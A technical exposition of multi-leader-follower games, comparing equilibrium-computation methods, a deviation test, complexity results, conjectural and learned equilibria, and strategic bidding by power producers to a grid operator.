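| Method | 2 leaders, smaller games | 2 leaders, larger games | 4 leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimise the sum of products | 2.1 | 6.0 | 3.8 |
| Price-consistent system | 8.4 | 11.3 | 10.1 |
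| Best response, taking turns | 11.6 | 35.9 | 30.0 |
| Best response, updating together | 16.5 | 62.1 | 47.2 |
| Smooth the conditions in stages | 690.6 | 1,083.5 | 192.5 |

The iteration counts are only a rough guide to running time, since an iteration of repeated best response involves one leader's problem and an iteration of the first method involves every leader's. A more serious limitation is that the follower's choice doesn't appear in the leaders' objectives in these random games, so the speeds are weak evidence of how well the methods handle leaders anticipating the follower's response. This may also be why the first four methods in the table found the same solution in 29 of the 30 games.

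The other games were less kind:

- In one small electricity market, only taking turns found a solution. Updating together went into a cycle, and the other methods couldn't satisfy the constraints.
- In another, staged smoothing found a point where both leaders earned more than at the point most of the other methods found.
- In the largest, a 14-node network with about 160 variables, five methods stopped at a solution in which nobody generates or sells any power.
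- In one highly nonconvex test game, every method converged and no two agreed.

The tests also included a small game from Pang and Fukushima's paper that has no equilibrium. With the direct formulations, the solver correctly reported that the conditions had no solution. Minimising the sum of products and both kinds of repeated best response still returned points, but at these points at least one leader could improve by an obvious small move. Repeated best response could not have settled there if it had used true best responses. It computed each leader's response with a local solver that isn't guaranteed to find even a strongly stationary point, so convergence meant only that the solver had stopped moving.

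No method did best in every case, so it is worth running two or three. If they agree, that is weak evidence that the answer is right, but different answers are a clear warning that the game may have several solutions or none.

### Smoothing the response and removing the smoothing

A modeller who has a formula for the response but is stuck at its kinks can smooth it and then reduce the smoothing in stages. Herty and colleagues give the following procedure for their family of quadratic games:

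1. Start with a large smoothing parameter ε, between 1 and 2, and solve the smoothed game.
2. Multiply ε by a fixed factor below 1.
3. Use the derivative of the equilibrium with respect to ε to predict where it will move, and start the next search from there.
4. Solve again, and stop when the answer no longer changes.

They prove that if the smoothed equilibria approach a limit as ε goes to zero, the limit is an equilibrium of the original game. Suppose some leader could gain an amount d by deviating from the limit. The costs are continuous, including in ε, so for small enough ε the same deviation would still gain at least d/6 in the smoothed game, which is impossible at an equilibrium. If the choice sets are compact, at least one limit exists, though different sequences of ε could lead to different limits.

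The proof requires equilibria of the smoothed games, not just stationary points. In this family, stationary points and equilibria are the same because each leader's smoothed cost is strictly convex, which isn't true of leader 2's cost in the stockpile game.

How small ε has to be depends on where the equilibrium lies relative to the kink. If two leaders with costs 2xᵢ² + y face the stockpile follower, each chooses ¼ in equilibrium, and the total is well away from the kink. Smoothing with ε = 0.1 gives 0.2416, and ε = 0.01 gives 0.2499, so the error falls roughly with the square of ε. Herty and colleagues saw the same pattern in their experiments. If the costs are xᵢ² + y instead, each leader chooses ½ and the total is exactly at the kink. Smoothing with ε = 0.1 then gives 0.41, and even ε = 0.001 gives only 0.495. An answer that keeps changing as ε shrinks may therefore still be converging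 slowly.

Their experiments compared two ways of solving each smoothed game. A Newton method, which uses second derivatives, did far better than a subgradient method, which uses only slopes and converged slowly. Both needed more iterations at ε = 0.1 than at ε = 1.6, which is why the procedure starts with a large ε. They left comparisons with EPEC methods for later work. Staged smoothing did poorly in Leyffer and Munson's table, but that was a different version, which smooths the complementarity conditions. In that version, the previous solution was rarely a helpful starting point. The prediction in step 3 is meant to supply a better one, but nobody has compared the two versions on the same games.

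### Charging leaders for an implausible follower

EPEC methods and smoothed responses usually need the follower's second derivatives, which can be expensive to compute in large problems. In their 2026 paper, Hori and colleagues avoid them. Each leader i gets its own copy yᵢ of the follower's choice and may set it freely, but pays a penalty if the follower wouldn't choose it. The penalty is ρ·h(x, yᵢ), where ρ is a large number and

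h(x, y) = g(x, y) − min over z in Y of [g(x, z) + |y − z|²/(2r)].

The function h measures how much the follower could reduce its cost by moving from y to a better choice z, minus a small penalty for the distance moved. It is never negative, and if the follower's cost is convex, it is zero exactly when y is a best response. The constant r must be small enough that the expression in brackets has a single minimum.

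In the three-firm market with r = ¼, the formula reduces to one third of the squared distance between y and the true response:

h = ⅓(y − (12 − x₁ − x₂)/2)².

Solving the two leaders' penalised problems gives each leader an output of 4ρ/(ρ − 1), which is 4.44 for ρ = 10, 4.04 for ρ = 100 and 4.004 for ρ = 1,000. These outputs are slightly too high because each leader can still plan on the follower producing a little less than it would. At ρ = 100, each leader plans on 1.90, but the follower would produce 1.96.

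A gradient-based solver for the reformulation uses the follower's first derivatives but not the second derivatives, and it also needs the best z for each y it tries. Hori and colleagues describe the reformulation as needing no derivatives of the follower's problem, which is true of writing it down but not of solving it this way.

The method doesn't require the follower's problem to be convex, but without convexity the answer may rely on a response the follower wouldn't choose. The penalty is then zero at every stationary point of the follower's problem, including the worst ones. Suppose the follower's cost is −y² for y between −1 and 1. Its best choices are y = −1 and y = 1, and its worst is y = 0. But h is zero at y = 0, so a leader that benefits from that choice can plan on it without penalty. The leaders' copies of y may also disagree when the follower has several best responses, as in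 the optimistic formulation.

As the penalty parameter ρ grows and the penalised games are solved more and more accurately, any limit of the solutions is provably an equilibrium of this optimistic kind. If the follower's problem isn't convex, the equilibrium is defined with the follower's stationary points instead of its best responses. The penalised games are nonconvex and may have no equilibrium, but they always have a point that satisfies all the leaders' first-order conditions.

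This combination is risky in the stockpile game, which has no equilibrium. If its penalised versions had equilibria for arbitrarily large ρ, the limit would be an equilibrium of the original game. So the penalised game has no equilibrium for large ρ either, but a program searching for stationary points can always find a stationary point to return. The paper contains no numerical tests, so we don't know how the method performs in practice.

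### Switching the follower on and off

The methods so far leave each leader's nonconvex problem to a local solver. A binary variable can make a global search possible. In the market, let b be 1 if the follower produces and 0 if it stays out, and replace ys = 0 with

y ≤ Mb and s ≤ M(1 − b),

where M is a number larger than y or s could ever be. A mixed-integer solver can then search both cases systematically, and if the costs are simple enough, it finds the leader's global best response. M needs some care. With M = 1, the model would forbid the follower's equilibrium output of 2. With an enormous M, rounding errors let the follower produce while b is practically zero.

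Franci, Fabiani and colleagues (2024), in *A Gauss-Seidel method for solving multi-leader-multi-follower games*, combine this with having the leaders take turns updating their choices. Their method is *proximal*, meaning that each update also penalizes large changes from the leader's previous choice. It is guaranteed to converge if the leaders' game has a potential. They try it on a model of competing ride-hailing platforms that anticipate their drivers' decisions.

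In their model, each leader has its own followers and a cost with two separate parts, one from interacting with rivals and one from interacting with its followers. A single shared follower doesn't fit this model, because one leader's move then changes the response that every other leader faces. The binary variables still work in that case, but the convergence guarantee doesn't automatically carry over. Turn-taking is safest when the reduced game has its own potential, because each exact best response then lowers that potential.

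Each complementarity condition can double the number of on-off combinations of the binary variables. A follower with 10 conditions can have up to 1,024 combinations, and one with 30 can have over a billion. Good solvers usually rule out most of these without examining them.

### The deviation test

Whichever method produced the candidate, the final check goes back to the definition of equilibrium:

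1. Fix the rivals' choices at their computed values.
2. Search the leader's entire choice set for its best choice, recomputing the follower's true response each time. Use neither the smoothed response nor the y that the solver returned.
3. Record how much the leader gains by switching to that choice.
4. Do the same for every leader and report the largest gain.

If the largest gain is zero, the candidate is an equilibrium. If it is a small positive number ε, the candidate is an ε-equilibrium. The gain is easier to judge when reported as a share of the leader's payoff.

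In the market, outputs of 4 and 4 pass the test with a gain of zero. If a modeller forgot the anticipation term and computed 3 and 3, the test would show a gain of 12.5%, which exposes the mistake. Small errors are harder to detect. At outputs of 4.1 each, a leader could gain only about 0.01, so accurate outputs require a tolerance much smaller than that.

The stockpile game shows why the test is necessary. In the smoothed version from Herty and colleagues, the follower's response has slope −½ with respect to each leader's choice wherever x₁ + x₂ = 1. The slope of leader 1's cost is then ½ − ½ = 0, and the slope of leader 2's is −½ + ½ = 0. So every point on the line meets both first-order conditions for every ε, no matter how small, and a solver may report any of these points with a residual of exactly zero.

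None of them is an equilibrium. In the original game, leader 1 can't gain anywhere on the line, but leader 2 can:

| Candidate (x₁, x₂) | Leader 2 earns | Leader 2's best deviation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | ½ | 0, which earns 1 | ½ |
| (¼, ¾) | ⅜ | 0, which earns ¾ | ⅜ |
| (½, ½) | ¼ | 0 or 1, which earns ½ | ¼ |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1, which earns ½ | ½ |

In the smoothed game with ε = 0.01, the gain at (½, ½) is still 0.24.

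Checking second derivatives would also have caught the error here. In the smoothed game, leader 2's cost has a second derivative of −1/(4ε) on the line, so leader 2 is at a local maximum of its cost. But second derivatives only describe the cost near a point. In the logit example with t = 0.05, the point where both defenders meet their first-order conditions is a local minimum of each one's cost, and only a global search finds that dropping protection altogether gives a lower cost.

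If a leader chooses only one or two numbers, the modeller can search globally with a fine grid, and the Lipschitz bound limits how far the true maximum can exceed the best value on the grid. With more numbers, it helps to divide the search by what the follower does. In the market, the leader's profit follows one formula when the follower produces and another when it doesn't, so the modeller can optimise each piece and compare the results. If a full search is impractical, a local search from many starting points can still disprove a candidate equilibrium by finding a better choice for a leader, though failing to find one doesn't prove the candidate correct.

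The test can also show that a game has no equilibrium. In the stockpile game, we can check a grid of 121 pairs of choices, where each leader chooses from 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. At every grid point, at least one leader can gain at least 0.15 by deviating. Any pair of choices is within 0.05 of a grid point in each coordinate, and neither leader's gain can change by more than 0.075 over that distance. If there were an equilibrium, where both gains are zero, both gains would be at most 0.075 at a nearby grid point, but no grid point has gains that small.

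More than one equilibrium can pass the test. In the market where the follower pays 3 per unit, outputs of 4.5 and 4.5 pass, and so do outputs of 3 and 6. Starting the computation from different points, or having the leaders move in a different order, may reveal other equilibria.

### How hard the problem is

*On the Computational Complexity of Quasi-Variational Inequalities and Multi-Leader-Follower Games* (Kapron and Samieefar, 2024) studies Pang and Fukushima's remedial models, in which leaders have only partial information about the follower. It proves that finding an approximate solution to these models is *PPAD-complete*. Problems in PPAD always have a solution, but the proof that one exists doesn't give a fast way to find it. A PPAD-complete problem is one of the hardest in the class, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in PPAD. No such algorithm is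 known, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

One half of the result is that the problem is no harder than PPAD. The proof translates the remedial model into a *quasi-variational inequality*, an equilibrium condition in which the set of allowed choices depends on the solution itself, and then applies a computational version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. It requires convex choice sets and the conditions under which Pang and Fukushima proved that a remedial solution exists.

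The proof that the problem is PPAD-hard uses games in which two leaders choose probabilities over finitely many actions and the followers have only one strategy. Finding an equilibrium then means finding a mixed Nash equilibrium of an ordinary two-player game, which was already known to be PPAD-complete. So the difficulty in these games comes entirely from the competition between the leaders.

The hardness result also applies to true leader-follower equilibria. If the follower has only one strategy, the remedial model and the original game are the same, so computing a true equilibrium is at least as hard as computing one in the remedial model, even in games where a true equilibrium is certain to exist. Membership in PPAD doesn't carry over, because a general game with several leaders may have no pure equilibrium and PPAD covers only problems that always have a solution. Deciding whether an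 equilibrium exists is a separate problem, which Gan and colleagues found to be NP-hard for their security games.

Both results are about the worst case, so a method can still be fast on games with helpful structure. The three-firm market only requires solving two linear equations, and games with a convex potential only require a single convex minimisation. But the results do mean that if a solver runs for a long time without an answer, this is no evidence that the game lacks an equilibrium.

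## Acting without knowing the follower's response

A firm choosing its output may know how much the follower produced in past years, but not how the follower would react to an output that nobody has tried. The methods for computing an equilibrium require the follower's response function or its cost function. A leader with neither must act on a guess, and the outcome then depends on the leaders' guesses and how they learn.

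### Conjectures in place of the response

Morri and colleagues give each leader a *conjecture* about every other player. If leader i chooses xᵢ, it expects the follower to choose γᵢʸ(xᵢ) and each other leader j to choose γᵢʲ(xᵢ). Leader i substitutes these functions into its cost and picks the xᵢ that minimizes the result. If every leader does this and the follower then responds optimally to their actual choices, the outcome is a *conjectural Stackelberg equilibrium*. The conjectures can be straight lines, polynomials or neural networks.

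In the three-firm market, suppose each leader correctly predicts what the others produce in equilibrium but may be wrong about how they would react to a change. It expects one more unit of its own to change its rival's output by r and the follower's by v. Its first-order condition is then p = xᵢ(1 + r + v), where p is the price. If each leader makes x, the follower's true response leads to a price of 6 − x, so

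x = 6/(2 + r + v).

The correct slopes are r = 0, because the rival can't see the change, and v = −½. With these slopes, each leader produces the usual 4. If both leaders wrongly expect no reaction from anyone, each produces 3 and earns 9 instead of 8.

The definition doesn't even require the leaders to predict outputs correctly. Once leader i has its conjectures, its own output is the only choice in its problem. Suppose each leader expects its rival to make nothing and the follower to make (12 − xᵢ)/2. Each leader then makes 6 and expects a price of 3. The actual price is zero, but the outcome is still a conjectural Stackelberg equilibrium.

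Morri and colleagues use the Lipschitz bound on a leader's reduced cost to limit how far that cost can be from its value in the true equilibrium. In the market, the difference is at most 18 times the distance between the leaders' choices and their equilibrium choices. Outputs of 3 and 3 are about 1.41 away from 4 and 4, so the bound allows a difference of about 25, but the actual difference is 1. A leader also can't calculate the bound without knowing the true equilibrium. The result does show that conjectures have little effect on the leaders' costs if they barely change the leaders' choices.

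### Can conjectures explain anything?

Any output x strictly between 0 and 6 is an equilibrium if the leaders' conjectures satisfy r + v = 6/x − 2. More generally, as Morri and colleagues acknowledge, any given point is an equilibrium under some set of conjectures. A modeller who may choose the conjectures after seeing the data can therefore explain any outcome, which leaves the model with no predictive power.

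An observer can't infer the conjectures from the equilibrium either. Any r and v that add up to −½ give outputs of 4, including the mistaken belief that the rival cuts back by half a unit while the follower doesn't change its output. Julien, Musy and Saidi (2011) prove in *The Stackelberg equilibrium as a consistent conjectural equilibrium* that infinitely many pairs of conjectures reproduce the Stackelberg outcome in a broader class of markets with several leaders.

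The usual reply is that conjectures must be *consistent*. In the version Timothy Bresnahan proposed in 1981, the reaction a player expects must have the same slope as the other player's actual best response near the equilibrium. This requirement is sensible for conjectures about the follower, which sees the leaders' choices and reacts to them. But a rival leader's best-response function describes what it would do if it knew firm 1's output, and in this game it chooses without knowing that output.

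The difference matters for the gradient that Morri and colleagues give for a leader at a Stackelberg equilibrium, which is the sum of the direct effect, the anticipation term and a term for the rivals' reactions. The definition of a leader-follower equilibrium holds rivals fixed, so the last term should be zero. At outputs of 4, 4 and 2, the direct effect and the anticipation term cancel. If the leader also expects its rival to cut output by half a unit in response, the extra term adds 2 to its marginal profit, and the leader wrongly concludes that it should expand. If both leaders reason this way, each produces 6 and the price is zero.

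Julien and colleagues found that when several leaders move simultaneously, their expectations about followers are consistent at the Stackelberg outcome, but their expectations about each other generally are not. The later claim by Morri and colleagues that consistent conjectural equilibria include all Stackelberg equilibria is therefore too strong for this case.

Requiring fully consistent conjectures in the three-firm market drives the price to zero. The only consistent linear conjecture is that the other leader will exactly offset any change in output, which leaves the follower nothing to react to. Each leader then expects the price to stay the same however much it sells, so it expands as long as the price is positive. A better requirement for this game is that leaders correctly predict everyone's equilibrium choices, expect no reaction from other leaders, and know the slope of the follower's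 response. This restores the first-order conditions of the leader-follower equilibrium.

Economists also dispute whether requiring conjectures to be consistent narrows the possible outcomes. *Consistent Conjectures Equilibria* (1988) shows that every outcome satisfies a more general definition that Bresnahan gave in 1983. By contrast, Menezes and Quiggin (2023), in *Competition in supply functions and conjectural variations*, prove that under certain conditions consistent conjectures give the same result as competition in supply schedules. A firm that has committed to a schedule changes its output when the price moves, so a rival is right to expect a reaction.

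Evolution might also favour consistent conjectures. Dixon and Somma (2003), in *The evolution of consistent conjectures*, model a large population in which firms meet in pairs and more profitable conjectures become more common. Possajennikov (2004), in *Evolutionary Stability of Constant Consistent Conjectures*, shows that conjectures stable under such a process are consistent.

The original chip market, with two firms and no separate follower, shows how this can happen. Against a rival that expects no reaction, a firm that expects its rival to cut output by half a unit for each unit it adds earns 18, as much as a Stackelberg leader, instead of 16. Its conjecture spreads, but two firms that both hold it earn only 11.52 each. A firm that expects a cut of two-thirds of a unit can then earn 12, and so on, until hardly any profit is left. This argument concerns large populations with a long history,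 so it gives little reason to expect consistent conjectures from two power companies new to a market.

### Learning conjectures before play

Morri and colleagues propose a two-stage algorithm called COSTAL, in which leaders learn their conjectures from data and then act on them:

1. Draw random choices for all the players.
2. Calculate the follower's best response to the leaders' choices and each leader's best response to everyone else's, and add random noise to each.
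3. Repeat this many times. For each leader, fit functions that predict each other player's response from that leader's own choice, minimising the squared error.
4. Start the game. Each leader repeatedly takes a small step that lowers its cost according to its conjectures.

The slope in step 4 combines the direct effect with the reactions the leader expects from its rivals and the follower. A leader needs only its own choice and conjectures to calculate it, so the leaders can update separately.

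The convergence theorem shows that the choices almost surely approach a local conjectural equilibrium if the slopes are bounded and Lipschitz and errors in measuring them average out. The step sizes must also shrink, but slowly enough that their sum is infinite, as with 1, ½, ⅓ and so on. The argument builds on work such as *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games* (Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff, 2019), in which a single leader follows its full gradient, including the follower's reaction, while the follower learns at a faster rate.

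However, the theorem takes the conjectures as given, and good training data can still produce bad ones. Suppose all outputs in the three-firm market lie between 0 and 6. Leader 1 trains on its own output alone, so its best prediction of the follower averages over leader 2's random outputs, which have a mean of 3. That prediction is (9 − x₁)/2. Its best prediction of leader 2, averaging over the follower's random outputs, is also (9 − x₁)/2. Leader 1 therefore expects a price of

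12 − x₁ − (9 − x₁)/2 − (9 − x₁)/2 = 3,

whatever it produces. It expands to its limit of 6, as does leader 2, and the price is zero. More data wouldn't help, since these lines are already the best fit. The example also exposes a missing condition in the theorem. The slope is constant, which satisfies the stated assumptions, but without the limit of 6 the leaders would expand forever. The theorem also has to assume that the choices stay bounded.

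Leaders can fix this by fitting one function that predicts the follower's output from both leaders' outputs, and holding the rival's output at its latest value when choosing their own. The fitted function is then the follower's true response, (12 − x₁ − x₂)/2, and small gradient steps lead to leader outputs of 4 and 4. Leaders must see each other's outputs after each round, but they don't need to predict each other's reactions.

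The training stage is also demanding, because step 2 adds every player's best responses to the data. Morri and colleagues point out that COSTAL needs no exchange of information among the players, which is true of step 4 but not of step 2. Real competitors have no reason to reveal what they would do in thousands of hypothetical situations, and they have some reason to lie.

### The Leader's Dilemma

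Morri and colleagues first test COSTAL on a game where two leaders choose positions between −2 and 2 and the follower chooses a target y. The follower wants y to be the average of the leaders' positions. With K = −1.5, leader i maximises

−(xᵢ − y)² + 1.5(1 − e^(−(xⱼ − y)²)).

Each leader wants to be close to the target and wants the other to be far from it. Plain gradient play, in which a leader treats y as fixed, ends with both leaders in the same place and a payoff of zero. COSTAL ends with the leaders apart and positive payoffs for every type of conjecture that Morri and colleagues tried. They infer that the conjectures let the leaders find an equilibrium that plain gradient play can't.

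But the plain method ignores the follower, so the comparison doesn't show that leaders need conjectures about each other. The reduced game is easy to solve. If the leaders are a distance d apart, the follower picks the midpoint and each leader is d/2 from the target. Writing u for d²/4, each earns

−u + 1.5(1 − e^(−u)).

This is highest when e^(−u) = 1/1.5, so u = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.405. The leaders then stand about 1.27 apart and earn about 0.09 each. Wherever one leader stands, the other can stand at this distance, so there is a continuum of equilibria. Standing together is not an equilibrium, because either leader would gain by moving away.

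So leaders that correctly anticipate the follower and take each other's positions as given already beat the baseline. Each gets 0.09, the highest payoff either can get when the follower responds optimally. The positions COSTAL found were off this line of equilibria, although some were close, so the leaders' payoffs were lower. A baseline of zero is also easy to beat, because any distance up to about 1.87 gives a positive payoff.

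### Olsder's game

The second test is a two-player game known as Olsder's paradox. Players 1 and 2 choose x₁ and x₂ to maximise

- player 1: (x₁ − 84)(−12.5x₁ + 21x₂ + 756)
- player 2: (x₂ − 50)(25x₁ − 50x₂ + 560).

These look like the profits of two sellers with unit costs of 84 and 50 who set prices for competing products. Morri and colleagues report four solutions:

| Solution | x₁ | x₂ | Player 1's payoff | Player 2's payoff |
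|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent conjectures | 164.4 | 81 | 32,320.8 | 19,220 |
| Player 1 leads | 138.04 | 65.11 | 21,411.6 | 11,415.8 |
| Simultaneous play | 123.98 | 61.6 | 19,979.8 | 6,722.13 |
| Highest total payoff | 300.04 | 150.98 | 38,141.2 | 56,548.7 |

The second row is slightly off. Player 2's best response is 30.6 + x₁/4, so player 1's payoff is (x₁ − 84)(1,398.6 − 7.25x₁). This is highest when x₁ is about 138.5, where player 1 earns about 21,499. The payoffs in the last row should be about 38,032 and 51,710. Neither correction changes the ranking.

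Paradoxically, both players do much better with consistent conjectures than with either standard solution. Player 1 expects player 2 to raise its price by 5/14 of any rise in player 1's price, and player 2 expects player 1 to raise its price by 1.2 times any rise in player 2's price. Both therefore charge more, which benefits them both.

This works only while neither player questions its conjecture. With player 2's price at 81, player 1 could cut its own to about 140 and earn about 39,600. If player 2 saw player 1's price of 164.4 and responded optimally, it would charge 71.7 instead of 81, leaving player 1 with only about 16,600. The first row of the table is therefore misleading for a leader whose follower really optimises.

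When the players choose simultaneously, COSTAL always yields more than the Nash payoffs, and player 1 earns more than it would as a Stackelberg leader. With only one opponent, there is no third player to average over, so each player can learn the other's best response exactly using a straight-line conjecture. Each then acts as if it were the leader, and they charge about 138.5 and 65.8 and earn about 22,160 and 11,560. Acting this way raises both players' profits in this market, though it severely reduces them in the output market. When player 1 actually leads and player 2 responds optimally, player 1 can earn at most 21,499, whether it uses COSTAL or not.

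### Learning from experiments

A leader can also learn during play by changing its choice slightly and watching what happens. *Conjectural Variations in Competitive Dynamic Pricing* (Light and Wang, 2026) studies several sellers who do this without knowing how demand depends on prices. Each seller sees its own sales and perhaps some rivals' prices. It varies its price around a current value, fits a straight line to the resulting sales, and moves partway towards the price that looks best.

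If sellers experiment with prices at the same times, a seller that can't see its rivals' prices attributes part of their effect on demand to its own price. Light and Wang prove that this error acts as a conjecture. Under certain conditions on demand, prices converge to the equilibrium for those conjectures, and the mean squared error after T periods shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√T. Prices converge to the Nash equilibrium if the sellers see all rival prices, or if the experiments they can't see are unrelated to the ones they can see.

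The same thing would happen with outputs in the three-firm market. Suppose each leader varies its output slightly, waits for the follower to respond, and records the price. Let ρ be the correlation between the two leaders' experiments, which are equally large. The true price is (12 − x₁ − x₂)/2, but a leader that looks only at its own output measures a slope of −(1 + ρ)/2. Each leader ends up making 12/(3 + ρ):

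| Correlation between experiments | Each leader's output | Price | Each leader's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 4.8 | 1.2 | 5.76 |
| 0 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 3.43 | 2.57 | 8.82 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 9 |

When their experiments are unrelated, the leaders reach the leader-follower equilibrium without modelling the follower, because the price they record already reflects its reaction. They reach the outputs that maximise their joint profit, without communicating, if the experiments are perfectly synchronised. Light and Wang suggest that synchronisation is plausible, since online sellers often share pricing software that updates prices at the same hours. Although correlation can raise prices, positively correlated experiments can push them below the Nash level if small sellers all watch one large seller.

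Leaders should not control for the follower's output in such a regression. If that output also varies for reasons unrelated to the leaders' outputs, a leader can estimate its effect separately. The coefficient on the leader's own output is then −1 instead of −½, because it excludes the follower's reaction. Leaders who use this estimate leave out the anticipation term and end up producing 3 each.

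### Treating the follower as data

A related field, *performative prediction*, studies decisions that change the data they are based on. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes two kinds of equilibrium for several decision-makers. In a Nash equilibrium, each decision-maker accounts for how its decision would change the data. In a *performatively stable equilibrium*, each treats the data as fixed, and its decision is best for the data that the current decisions produce.

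If the data are the follower's output, each leader in the three-firm market produces 4 at the Nash equilibrium and 3 at the stable outcome. A leader can check the stable outcome more easily because it only needs to know the follower's current output, but this check ignores how the follower would respond to a change in the leader's own output.

*Towards Performatively Stable Equilibria in Decision-Dependent Games for Arbitrary Data Distribution Maps* (Zhong, Liu and Liu, 2025) analyses players that repeatedly find an equilibrium for the latest data, act on it and collect new data. This process converges if the players' own costs respond more strongly to their decisions than the data do, measured in a way that players can estimate from gradients along the way. In the three-firm market the two responses are equal, so convergence isn't guaranteed, but the process still converges. If the follower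 starts by making nothing, the leaders make 4 each and the follower responds with 2, which is the leader-follower equilibrium. The leaders then take the follower's 2 as fixed and cut back to 3.33 each, and they continue towards 3.

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) needs no such condition. It uses *regret*, which is how much worse a learner has done in total than the best fixed choice would have done on the same data. If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, then choosing at random among the learner's T past decisions is stable up to an error of regret divided by T. This holds even if the response jumps, and the result extends to several players. The paper stresses that a stable decision need not be the best one. Regret is a limited measure for a leader because it compares choices on the same data, while a different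 choice would have led the follower to produce different data.

### What the leader has to see

A leader that does want to anticipate the follower can sometimes do so with very little information. In *Active Inverse Methods in Stackelberg Games with Bounded Rationality* (2025), the leader knows the form of the follower's cost function but not its parameters, and chooses actions partly to learn them. In the three-firm market, leaders that don't know the follower's unit cost c can calculate it from a single exact observation. If they make Q in total and the follower makes a positive amount y, then c = 12 − Q − 2y.

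If the follower stays out, the leaders learn only that c is at least 12 − Q. Suppose the leaders believe that c is 3 and produce 4.5 each to keep the follower out, when c is really 5. The follower produces nothing, as they expected, so they see nothing that contradicts their belief. A leader that cut its output to 4 would expect the follower to enter and its own profit to fall from 13.5 to 13. But the follower would stay out, and the leader would earn 14. The leaders can therefore go on deterring a follower that would stay out anyway, unless one of them cuts its output despite expecting a small loss.

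*Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types* (Bollini, Bacchiocchi et al., 2026) studies one leader facing a follower whose payoffs change at random from round to round. The leader knows neither the possible payoffs nor their probabilities. If it sees only the follower's actions, no algorithm can guarantee that its average shortfall from the best commitment goes to zero. If it also learns the follower's payoffs after each round, it can keep its total shortfall over T rounds to roughly √T, so the average does go to zero as T grows.

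The follower may also still be learning its own payoffs. Donahue, Immorlica and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Decentralized Learning on Player Utilities in Stackelberg Games*, show that in the worst case at least one player falls short of its Stackelberg payoff by an amount that grows in proportion to T. Small mistakes by the follower can greatly reduce the leader's payoff. Against a weaker benchmark that allows for such mistakes, they achieve a total shortfall of about T^(2/3) for both players and prove that no pair of algorithms can improve on this rate. Their leader starts learning only after the follower's responses have partly settled, because early responses can be misleading.

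These two results concern a single leader, and the problem is harder when rival leaders are also learning. *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026) models generators that know neither the network nor the market's rules, and describes finding each one's best strategy as intractable in general because the others keep changing theirs. Simulated generators can still learn to use market power. In *PowerMarketJax* (2026), generators that trained on their own profits learned to bid about 1.5 times their marginal cost in one test market, and 1.07 to 1.29 times in two others. They still missed much of the profit available to them jointly. For example, a cheap nuclear plant almost never sets the market price, so it gains little by raising its bid alone.

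## Applying the method: power producers bidding to one grid operator

In many electricity markets, power producers lead by submitting bids, and the grid operator follows by deciding how much each one generates. A bid states how much a producer would charge for any amount of power. The operator looks for the amounts that meet demand at the lowest total bid cost without overloading any line.

The operator can be the follower even though it has no profit motive, because a follower only needs a cost to minimise, here the total bid cost. The operator is easier to predict than a rival firm because its decision rule is public. It is also easy to exploit because it treats bids as true costs.

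### Two producers and a fixed demand

Suppose two producers must supply 10 units between them. Making q units costs either producer q²/2, so its marginal cost is q. Producer i bids the cost curve aᵢq + q²/2, where it can choose any aᵢ from 0 to 20 and aᵢ = 0 is the honest bid.

The operator sees both bids and chooses outputs that add up to 10 and minimise

a₁q₁ + q₁²/2 + a₂q₂ + q₂²/2.

If both produce, their marginal bids must be equal, since otherwise the operator could save money by shifting output to the cheaper one. So a₁ + q₁ = a₂ + q₂, and therefore

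q₁ = 5 + (a₂ − a₁)/2.

The operator pays both producers the same price per unit, 5 + (a₁ + a₂)/2, which is what one more unit of demand would add to the total bid cost. The follower passes the L/μ test with L = μ = 1, so its list of outputs never moves further than the list of bids.

The price equals a₁ + q₁, so producer 1's profit is a₁q₁ + q₁²/2. Its first-order condition is

q₁ − ½(a₁ + q₁) = 0.

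The first term is the direct effect. If outputs stayed the same, adding 1 to the bid would add 1 to the price of every unit sold. The second is the anticipation term, which is negative because the operator responds to the higher bid by moving half a unit to the rival.

The condition simplifies to a₁ = q₁, which gives a₁ = (10 + a₂)/3. Producer 2's condition has the same form, so the only solution is a₁ = a₂ = 5. Each producer still produces 5, as under honest bidding, but the price doubles from 5 to 10 and each producer's profit triples from 12.5 to 37.5. These bids are an equilibrium because each producer's profit is concave in its own bid while both produce, and a producer that bids too high to sell anything earns nothing.

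At equilibrium, the direct effect is +5 and the anticipation term is −5. Anticipation led the leaders to produce more in the three-firm output market, but here it is the only thing that keeps their bids down. A modeller who held the operator's decision fixed would therefore predict that both producers bid 20.

With identical producers, high bids only move money from buyers to producers. If producer 2's marginal cost is 4 higher than producer 1's, high bids also make generation more expensive. The cheapest split of output is 7 and 3, which costs 41, but in equilibrium the producers make 6 and 4, which costs 42. More competition lowers the price. With n identical producers making 5 each, the price is 5n/(n − 1), which is 7.5 for three producers and about 5.6 for ten.

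### A line that carries nothing

Now the identical producers are in separate towns, each with a demand of 5, connected by a line that can carry up to K units. The operator sets a separate price in each town, equal to the marginal bid of the producer there. If both bid 5, each producer serves its own town and no power flows over the line.

Suppose K = 2 and producer 1 raises its bid while producer 2 stays at 5. At first, producer 1 loses half a unit of sales for every 1 it adds to its bid. When its bid reaches 9, imports fill the line, and producer 1 faces no competition for the 3 units its town still needs. Producer 1's profit falls from 37.5 at a bid of 5 to 31.5 at a bid of 9, then rises to 64.5 at the maximum bid of 20. It is therefore no longer an equilibrium for both producers to bid 5.

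No other pair of bids is an equilibrium. If producer 1 bids 20, producer 2's best reply is 16, the highest bid at which it still fills the line to the other town. Producer 1's best reply to 16 is 12, and producer 2's best reply to that is 8. Producer 1 then does best by giving up exports and returning to 20. The producers come closest to a pure equilibrium when both bid about 9.7, where either could still gain about 3.6, or 6% of its profit, by changing its bid.

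| Line capacity | Pure equilibrium | Price in each town |
|---|---|---|
| No line | Both bid 20 | 25 |
| Up to about 3.2 | None | – |
| About 3.2 or more | Both bid 5 | 10 |

A large enough line cuts the buyers' total bill from 250 to 100 without carrying any power in equilibrium, because a producer that bid high would lose too many sales to imports. The required capacity depends on the bid cap. If producers could bid at most 10, a capacity of about 1.8 would be enough to support bids of 5.

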